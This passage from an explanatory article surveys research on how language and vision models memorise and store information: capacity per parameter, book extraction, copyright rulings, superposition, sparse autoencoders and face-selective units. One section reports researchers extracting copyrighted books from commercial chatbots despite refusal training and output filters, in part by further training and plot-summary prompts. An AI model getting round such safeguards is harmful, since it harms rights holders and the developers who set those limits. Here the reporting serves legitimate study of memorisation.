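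That estimate assumes good conditions. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of every useful text reduced the drop to a factor of 2, apparently because the model learned to tell the two kinds of text apart.

Some of their other experiments bear on how the weights store facts. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models without any MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, which means attention weights can store facts, whether or not they store most of them in ordinary models. A model with 32 alternative blocks of MLP weights held only 1.3 times less than a standard model with the same total number of weights, even though it used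 just 8.8 per cent of its weights for each token.

### Why the figures differ

Measurements from 2026 range more widely. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with one token for each name. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used random sequences like those of Morris and colleagues, but stored them in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a model whose own weights stay frozen. Song and Ye measured the capacity of their networks using random labels.

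| Study | What the networks memorised | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 1 million steps | 3.51 (16-bit weights), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per name | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04 to 2.19 |
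| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, in adapters | 256,000 steps | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, in all weights | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 passes | 0.785 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in training. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, readings were 14 to 34 per cent lower when training stopped at 16,000 steps than at 256,000, when they were still rising slowly. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. Both tend to discourage memorisation and probably explain much of the low figure, although Song and Ye did not measure capacity without them. Their networks were also tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters.

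The studies also differ in what they count as stored. Morris and colleagues give partial credit, so if a network saves 300 of the 704 bits in a sequence, those 300 count. Basareh and colleagues count a dataset as stored only if the network's top answer is right for every fact. Song and Ye subtract bits for confident wrong answers, whereas the measure Morris and colleagues use never goes below zero. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also have to learn the sentences that express them.

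The number of bits stored per parameter depends on which weights are counted. Basareh and colleagues' largest dataset had 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible answers, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that could learn it had just 4,617 weights in its attention and MLP layers. That is 152 bits per parameter, more than even a 32-bit weight can hold. But the network has another 316,000 weights in the table that gives each name its own list of numbers, and including them lowers the figure to 2.18. Basareh and colleagues emphasise that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width, and within the range they tested it does. However, each new name also adds a row to the table, so the total number of weights still grows roughly in step with the information.

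Even for a fixed number of weights, capacity depends on where they are. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, adapters attached to MLP layers held 1.5 times as much information as adapters of about the same size attached to attention layers. An adapter on top of a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, but this rose to 3.23 when they added one trainable number that scaled the network's outputs. Without this scaling, the frozen network could not produce confident predictions, which limited how much memory anyone could measure.

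None of these experiments used a large commercial model, since nobody knows exactly how many bits of information its training data contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates the size of such models from how well they answer factual questions. Li's 1,400 questions, such as when a little-known institution was founded, cover seven levels of obscurity. Li put them to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number in use. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, and the method underestimates the size of models that decline to answer. The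 results support the idea that obscure facts take up room in the weights, but they don't give a number of bits per parameter.

### The sum for a large model

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

and 28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion is about 0.002 bits per token.

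The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from networks hundreds of times smaller, so it may not apply exactly to an 8-billion-parameter model. But even if the model used all 16 bits of every weight for storage, it would hold less than 0.009 bits per training token. Llama 2, which compressed Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, needed close to 3 bits per token, assuming about four characters to a token. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore cannot hold most of its training data word for word. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 10 billion tokens of such text would fill its whole capacity, and that is less than a thousandth of what it trained on.

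An average this low rules out a model that contains all its training data, but a model could still contain complete copies of some texts. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. As an uncompressed text file, it takes about 2.2 million bits, less than a ten-thousandth of the model's capacity. We can't determine from the average whether a model contains a particular book.

### Testing individual books

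In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this to the end of the book, starting ten characters later each time.

The probability of a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every token a 90 per cent chance would produce the whole passage only 0.5 per cent of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. To check this threshold, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations,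 no passage had a probability close to the threshold.

Researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on randomly chosen passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, and could extract about 0.6 per cent of them. The share varied enormously from book to book. The table covers three models and two books that all three had trained on. It shows how much of each book each model could reproduce, in pieces, at three levels of probability.

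| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
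| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the entire book. The two Llama models have almost the same number of weights, so size doesn't explain the difference.

Counting only exact matches misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes passages that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but reproduced with at most five small edits more than 80 per cent of the time.

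### Which texts survive

Repetition is the best-documented reason a model keeps a text. Famous books appear in many copies, and readers quote them all over the internet. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could complete only four short stretches of one such book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which probably appeared many times elsewhere in its training data.

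That observation comes from data that nobody controlled. Tan and colleagues tested repetition directly by planting random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits, in an adapter's training data. After three passes through the data, the adapter had kept these amounts on average:

| Times the identifier appeared in the data | Bits kept, out of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

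The distinctiveness of a text also matters, partly because predictable wording leaves little to memorise as researchers define it. Training also makes larger corrections for tokens that the model predicted badly, which pushes the model towards storing names, numbers and unusual wording. But distinctiveness alone doesn't preserve a text. The identifiers that appeared once were as unpredictable as the others, yet the adapter kept only a sixth of their bits. A text is most likely to leave many bits of its own in the weights if it appears many times and the rest of the data doesn't predict it.

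### Commercial models and a disputed result

Companies train their chatbots to refuse to recite copyrighted books, and often filter the output too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered large parts of some books from commercial models in August and September 2025. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the share of the book they obtained almost word for word was:

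| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than the figure shows. Most of the experiments with other copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent or less.

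*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested three commercial models on 81 books. The researchers trained the models further on other books, then gave them plot summaries and asked for the corresponding passages. They reported that the models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the figure of 85 to 90 per cent. The study that produced it counted any run of five matching words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance, especially when the researchers generate about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. The plot summaries might also have given away some of the wording, and the study did not run the same test on books the models couldn't have memorised. Cooper accepts that the longest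 matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are real extractions. The study is therefore good evidence that further training can bring out memorised passages, but its figure does not reliably measure how much of a book the weights hold.

Morris and colleagues point out that people can get a language model to output almost any string, so an output alone doesn't prove memorisation. This objection applies in principle to every extraction study, but a long match with unusual text is much harder to explain without memorisation when the prompt is short and doesn't contain that text.

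### Do the weights contain copies in law?

Courts have given conflicting answers. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights organisation, that memorised works inside a model can be infringing copies, as can the model's outputs. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Also in November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty's photographs. The Munich court confirmed its position in July 2026 in a case about six songs and the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file and concluded that a model contains a copy of a song if people can recover the song from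 it.

The comparison with compressed data fits *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B much better than it fits *Sandman Slim* in the same model. Even for memorised works, recovery can depend on chance. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that for many works, the same prompt may produce hundreds of outputs that don't match for every exact 50-token passage. Courts that look for copies in the weights will have to decide how often a passage must come out before it counts as a copy.

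## Does compression give each feature its own place?

Theory predicts that a network with little room will make the features it learns share units rather than give each its own. A layer of 1,000 units has only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and text contains far more than 1,000 features that help to predict the next word. The network could represent 1,000 of them separately and ignore the rest, or it could represent many more along overlapping directions that occasionally interfere with each other. The second option, called superposition, can give the lower loss because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features rarely occur together. Few sentences mention Martin Luther King, for example, and fewer still mention both him and the Space Needle.

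### When sharing pays

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the choice in networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is usually zero, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

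Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant b (the bias), and turns negative results into zero. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance. Overlap between two directions causes interference, as overlap between two keys did in the four-number memory.

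The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either present (1), with probability p, or absent (0). The network could represent the first feature perfectly and always output 0 for the second, for an expected error of p. Or it could give them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, where a positive h means the first feature is present and a negative h means the second is. This fails only if both are present, because h is then zero and the network outputs 0 for both, so the expected error is 2p². If each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, sharing the dimension reduces the expected error from 0.05 to 0.005.

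The ReLU is essential here because a linear readout can never explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the network's own next layer could read almost perfectly.

Whether features share a dimension also depends on their importance. If the second feature counts a tenth as much as the first, ignoring it gives a loss of only 0.1p, while sharing gives 1.1p², so sharing is better only when p is below 1 in 11. When Elhage and colleagues varied rarity and importance in trained networks, the extra feature was missing, shared a dimension or had one to itself, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes.

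The same thing happened with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and left out the other three. When each was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network represented the four most important as two opposite pairs and left out the fifth. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this a partial representation, because some features overlap while others are left out. When each was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, the network represented all five in a pentagon.

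### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If every direction has length 1, the overlap is cos 72° = 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 between non-neighbours. With no bias, the network gives these readings when the active features have a value of 1:

| Active | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
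|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the active feature reads 1, as it should, and the ReLU sets the two readings of −0.81 to 0. The active feature's neighbours still read 0.31, but a negative bias can bring those readings down to 0 as well. If the directions are 1.2 long and the bias is −0.45, for example, the active feature reads about 1 and all the others read 0. But this also shrinks weak signals, so a feature with a value of 0.5 reads only 0.27.

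No bias can correct the error in the third row. The two features present each read 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The bias just described removes both real features and leaves only the absent one. A better readout wouldn't help either, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The activations are therefore exactly the same as if feature 2 alone had been present with a value of 0.62.

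This interference does little harm because it is rare. If each of five independent features is present in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 2 per cent. Features that tend to occur together would interfere more often, and Elhage and colleagues found that training placed them at right angles where there was room. It placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

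### A direction instead of a unit

The two dimensions of the pentagon are two units, A and B. If feature 1 points along A, the activations for each feature on its own are:

| Feature | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit A responds to all five features and unit B to four. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If an experimenter switches off unit B, feature 1 still reads 1, but features 3 and 4 become impossible to tell apart, and features 2 and 5 look like a faint feature 1. The experimenter might conclude that feature 1 is stored in A and the other four depend on B.

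But the readings depend only on the angles between the directions. If we turn the whole pentagon by 90 degrees, feature 1 lies entirely in unit B, but the network still gives the same output for every input. So in this network, chance in training determines which unit a feature appears in. Each feature has a definite direction relative to the others, and that direction generally involves many units.

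Two dimensions have room for few nearly perpendicular directions, but the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016. A layer can therefore represent a huge number of features, provided few are active at once. The limit on computing new features is tighter. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen set of pairwise combinations of features, such as "Space" together with "Needle". If such a network has a fixed number of layers, each m units wide, and weights of limited precision, the number of combinations it can compute grows no faster than about m²/log m. This limit comes from the same counting argument as the capacity for facts, since a layer has only about m² weights.

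Polysemantic units don't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each with its own unit. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both, but the features stay at right angles to each other. They also cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found that units can become polysemantic by chance even in networks with room for every feature, because the random starting weights favour the same unit for several features.

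### Searching for the directions

In a toy model, researchers can read the directions off W. In a real network they know neither the features nor their directions, and have to infer both from activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer.
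2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where both b's are learned constants.
3. A decoder rebuilds x by adding up one learned direction for each entry of f, multiplied by the size of that entry.
4. Training minimises the squared error of the copy plus a penalty for using many entries at once.

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from a few directions in a large dictionary, which is how x would have been formed if the network uses superposition. Researchers then look at the texts that give a direction a high value and try to name what those texts have in common.

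*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The features were easier to interpret than individual units. For 82 per cent of the features, no unit's activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's. If the features are real, examining units one at a time would miss most of them.

It is hard to know whether they are the model's own features, though. Sparse autoencoders never copy the activations perfectly, and the remainder goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a larger dictionary tends to split a broad concept into many narrow ones, and how features that often occur together can merge into a single entry. The number of "places" therefore depends partly on the dictionary size researchers chose.

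*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance, usually a fairly good result, but one of the three found only 3 of the features. When some features were more common than others, the best type found 43 per cent of them and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all among the most frequent. Real activations may be easier or harder, but the bias towards frequent features is a problem for anyone looking for a rare fact or a single memorised text.

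The method also assumes that each feature is one straight direction in one layer. According to Shi and colleagues, some quantities in language models vary along curves, and some concepts take up several dimensions. Even when the method works, it shows only where activity appears.

### Do large models use superposition?

Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Much of the evidence for it is that individual units respond to unrelated things, and that sparse autoencoders find directions that are easier to interpret than those units.

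Larger models have lower losses, and the improvement follows a regular curve known as a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether superposition could explain this curve. In their version of the toy model, some features are more common than others. With little superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and its loss depends on how often the missing ones appear. With strong superposition, it represents them all, and the loss comes mainly from interference. The average squared overlap between directions is about 1/m, where m is the network's width, so the loss should also fall in proportion to 1/m, halving when the width doubles.

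They then examined four families of open language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's last weight matrix, which turns the final activations into predictions. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removed about 47 per cent of it, close to the predicted 50 per cent.

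The result about overlaps is weaker evidence than it sounds. These models have vocabularies of over 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors have to overlap unless most of them are zero. Random vectors in m dimensions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The match in the loss is more informative, because the toy model could have predicted the wrong exponent. But wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how much of the improvement comes from depth. Their analysis of overlaps covers only the last matrix, where the candidate features are known in advance, so it doesn't show that the middle layers, where a model might recall a fact, store features the same way.

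### Units that do carry one feature

The pentagon can turn freely because nothing in that network distinguishes the directions of its two units from any other pair of directions. The list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer is similar. Inside an MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. This sets the directions of single units apart from other directions and makes features more likely to line up with them.

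Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a toy model with ten features and five units. These are the best solutions they found:

| Share of inputs in which each feature is present | Units with one feature | Units with several | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
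| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In this model, a feature is most likely to get its own unit if it is common and important. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler model, solved by Scherlis and colleagues, with a similar result. The most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions, but only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. (Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values.) A yes-or-no feature passes this threshold if it is present in fewer than about 21 per cent of inputs or more than about 79 per cent.

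Recent work on language models has found more structure in individual units than many researchers expected. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". About 200 MLP units were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is about as compact as an explanation built from sparse autoencoder features. These units were measured just after the nonlinear function. Using the MLP's output instead, after the second weight matrix had mixed the units, required about 100 times as many components. This fits the idea that the nonlinear function aligns features with units.

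Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model without choosing a task first. They estimated which MLP units most influenced each of ten million predictions, grouped the units that often appeared together, and tested the groups on new text. One group of six units, spread over six layers, promotes words starting with a vowel when the previous word is "an". The researchers used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much an intervention changed the model's predictions. They ran this test on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and left four units that matter for many kinds of text switched on.

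| Switched off, out of 86,016 MLP units in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six units | 4.99 |
| All units except the four general ones | 3.15 |
| All units except the six and the four general ones | 0.053 |

This is about as clear a case of localisation as any found in a language model, but the six units don't have separate functions. One unit in layer 14 restores most of the effect on its own, yet switching off any one of the six changes almost nothing, because the others compensate. An experimenter who switched units off one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

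Shilov and colleagues found that groups of up to 128 units could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of prompts, against about 3 per cent for random groups. Common phrases made up 31 per cent of the prompts they could explain and classify, grammar 15 per cent, and retrieval and computation together only 3 per cent. They suggest that dedicated units are worthwhile for frequent tasks that need an exact answer, which agrees with the toy models. But frequent behaviours are also easier to find with their method, which covers only the last position in the text, so it may have missed groups in the remaining prompts. The results also do not rule out that the units in a group do other things.

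A model's design also affects how much features share units. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared ordinary models with models that run only some blocks of MLP weights for each token, as Kimi K3 does. Units in the second kind were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the models used a smaller share of their blocks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights had to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. The parts of these models that performed simple tasks often contained units that matched natural concepts.

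## Where do networks represent faces?

Faces are a good test of whether a network can store something it has learned in a particular place, because neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the brain does this with faces. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) describe the two sides in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. One side cites regions of the visual cortex that respond strongly to faces, and people who lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage. The other cites evidence that activity outside those regions also carries information about faces, and that activity inside them carries information about other things. Researchers have found both kinds of evidence in artificial networks, where they can record or switch off any unit.

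### Faces as sums of other faces

One early way of compressing faces is simple enough that we can look at every part of the result. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, built a recognition system on a method that Sirovich and Kirby had developed for storing photographs:

1. Treat each photograph as a list of pixel values. Average the training photographs and subtract the average from each one.
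2. Find the pattern of pixel changes that accounts for the largest share of the remaining differences between photographs. Then find the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for most of what is left, and so on.
3. Keep the first few patterns, known as eigenfaces, and discard the rest.
4. Describe each face by one coefficient per eigenface, which is the dot product of the eigenface with the photograph minus the average.

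Adding the eigenfaces back together in the right proportions gives an approximate copy of the photograph:

face ≈ average face + c₁ × eigenface 1 + c₂ × eigenface 2 + …

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs of 10,000 pixels each and keep 50 eigenfaces.

| What we store | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The average face | 10,000 |
| 50 eigenfaces of 10,000 pixels | 500,000 |
| 50 coefficients for each of 1,000 faces | 50,000 |
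| Total | 560,000 |

The original photographs take 10 million numbers, about 18 times as many. The quality of the copies depends on how alike the photographs are. Sirovich and Kirby used 115 photographs of white men, taken under controlled conditions, and could rebuild them from 40 patterns with an error of about 2 per cent.

Turk and Pentland describe an eigenface as "a sort of ghostly face". Each one covers the whole picture rather than just a nose or a pair of eyes, because the method groups pixels that change together, and differences in lighting, skin tone or head shape change pixels all over the face. A separate nose pattern would appear only if noses varied independently of everything else. Good compression doesn't require these particular patterns. If we rotated the 50 eigenfaces together within the space they span, like the pentagon of features in the toy model, we would get 50 different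 patterns that rebuild every photograph equally well.

The training photographs share the same storage, as in the memory made of four numbers, because each eigenface is a weighted sum of all the photographs after subtracting their average. Only the short list of coefficients is specific to one face.

The same system can run as a small linear network. The eigenfaces are then the weights between the pixels and the hidden units, and the coefficients are the hidden units' activations. These activations aren't enough to tell whether a picture contains a face, because many pictures that look nothing like a face produce the same coefficients as one. Turk and Pentland therefore also measured the distance between a picture and its reconstruction from the eigenfaces. This distance was 29.8 and 58.5 for two faces from the training set, and 5,217.4 for a picture that wasn't a face.

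The eigenface system was tested on about 2,500 photographs of 16 people, using seven eigenfaces computed from one photograph of each person. It named the right person 96 per cent of the time when the lighting changed, 85 per cent when the angle of the head changed, and 64 per cent when the size of the head changed. Size matters because eigenfaces are tied to particular pixels, and a larger head moves the eyes and mouth to different pixels. A network that recognises faces of any size needs several layers and nonlinear units.

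### A face unit learned without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) asked whether a deep network would develop a face detector without being told which pictures contained faces. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights to reproduce its input, with a penalty that encouraged sparse activity. Training took three days on 1,000 computers.

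The researchers then tested every unit on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, counted any activation above the threshold as "face", and kept the best result.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit with random weights, before training | 67.0% |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
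| Best of 100,000 simple templates cut from training images | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

The best unit at detecting faces made about half as many mistakes as always answering "no face" would. When Le and colleagues computed the input that would activate it most, the result looked like a face. They also found units that detected cat faces and human bodies with about 75 and 77 per cent accuracy, respectively.

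Le and colleagues used an automatic detector to remove training pictures with faces and trained the network again. Its best unit then did no better than a template, so the original unit's response to faces depended on weights learned from faces. The experiment only shows where activity appears, however. Le and colleagues did not switch the original unit off, so we don't know whether the network relied on it. That unit also misclassified almost one picture in five, so other units could still contribute a lot.

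### Switching off face units

Prince and colleagues did try switching units off. They trained AlexNet, a standard image network, on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection without category labels. It learned to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.

To find face units, Prince and colleagues borrowed a procedure called a localiser from brain imaging. Neuroscientists show a person pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and other objects, and look for parts of the brain that respond more strongly to one category than to the rest. Prince and colleagues showed the network the same pictures and ran a statistical test on each unit. Every layer contained some selective units, and later layers tended to have more. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7 per cent of the units were selective for faces, bodies,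 scenes or words. Their selectivity persisted on a second set of 400 colour pictures showing a wider range of objects.

The lesion experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read ImageNet's 1,000 categories from the network's last layer. The right category was among its five best guesses for 61.5 per cent of pictures.
2. They set the activations of all the face units to zero, in every layer, and recorded how much accuracy changed for each category.
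3. They did the same for the body units, the scene units and the word units.
4. They compared the four lists of 1,000 changes.

Switching off each of the four groups harmed largely different categories, which suggests that the groups don't all do the same general work. The average correlation between the lists was 0.02, and between faces and scenes it was −0.21. The ten categories that suffered most without the face units lost an average of 53.2 percentage points of accuracy, but switching off the scene units raised accuracy for those ten by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues picked the ten categories with one set of pictures and measured the damage with another, so choosing the worst cases doesn't explain the size of the effect. When they switched off random groups of the same size, the damage hardly varied from category to category.

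The results are less tidy when we look at what the network could no longer recognise.

| Units switched off | Categories that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face units | Dog breeds, and objects often pictured with people, such as seat belts and cradles |
| Body units | Animals and clothing |
| Scene units | Places and large objects |
| Word units | Insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

ImageNet has no category for human faces, so the experiment couldn't test whether the face units are needed to tell people apart. It did show that they matter for recognising dogs and seat belts. A unit is called a face unit because, of the localiser pictures, faces activate it most, but it may well respond to other things too. The link between words and insects is even less obvious. Prince and colleagues suggest that it may arise because ImageNet contains little text, or because letters and insects both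 have thin lines.

They also checked whether switching off a group of units reduced accuracy more for the categories that activated it strongly. It usually did, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. That correlation is fairly strong, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in damage between categories.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a single image network to identify people by their faces and to categorise objects. They did not build in a separate route for faces. The training covered 1,714 people, according to Miao (2025), who uses the same network. Lado (2025), who also studied it, describes a distinct set of face-specific filters whose removal selectively impairs the face task. Dobs and colleagues found some segregation for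 other visual categories too, to varying degrees.

### Inside a face network

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), Parde, Hill and colleagues studied a network trained only on faces. It had learned to recognise people from 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 individuals, and its final layer represented each picture with 512 units. The researchers gave it about 22,000 pictures of 3,531 people and tested how many of those units they could delete before the layer stopped being useful.

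The identification score is how often two pictures of the same person had more similar activations than two pictures of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Units kept, chosen at random | Identification score |
|---|---|
| 512 | About 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

It made little difference which units they kept. But the units' responses were almost uncorrelated, so each one added something new about who was in the picture.

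The same 512 units also carried information that the network was never required to output. A simple classifier using all 512 could identify whether the picture showed a man or a woman 91.1 per cent of the time, and a similar method could estimate the angle of the head to within about 7 degrees. This information was spread much more thinly across the units, and estimates of the angle from only 32 of them were no better than chance.

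| Property | Units with a significant effect | Share of the average unit's variation it explains | Largest share in any unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| Gender | 71.5% | 0.45% | 4.1% |
| Viewpoint | 54.7% | 0.20% | 1.8% |

The 69 per cent figure for identity is somewhat inflated. With only about six pictures per person, identity would appear to explain about 16 per cent of the variation even in a unit that responded at random, though 69 per cent is still far higher than that.

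Each of these units helps to separate thousands of people, and its low responses are as informative as its high ones. The layer as a whole also contains accurate information about gender and viewpoint that hardly shows in any single unit. An experimenter who recorded from the units one at a time would probably conclude, wrongly, that they were tuned to particular people and carried no information about gender or viewpoint.

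Parde and colleagues could separate the three properties by looking at directions instead of units. They applied the method behind eigenfaces to the network's activations instead of pixels, and ranked the resulting directions by how much variation each explained. Identity mostly occupied the first 150 directions, gender roughly the next 50, and viewpoint the ones after that. The properties had separate directions even though every unit mixed all three, as can happen in superposition.

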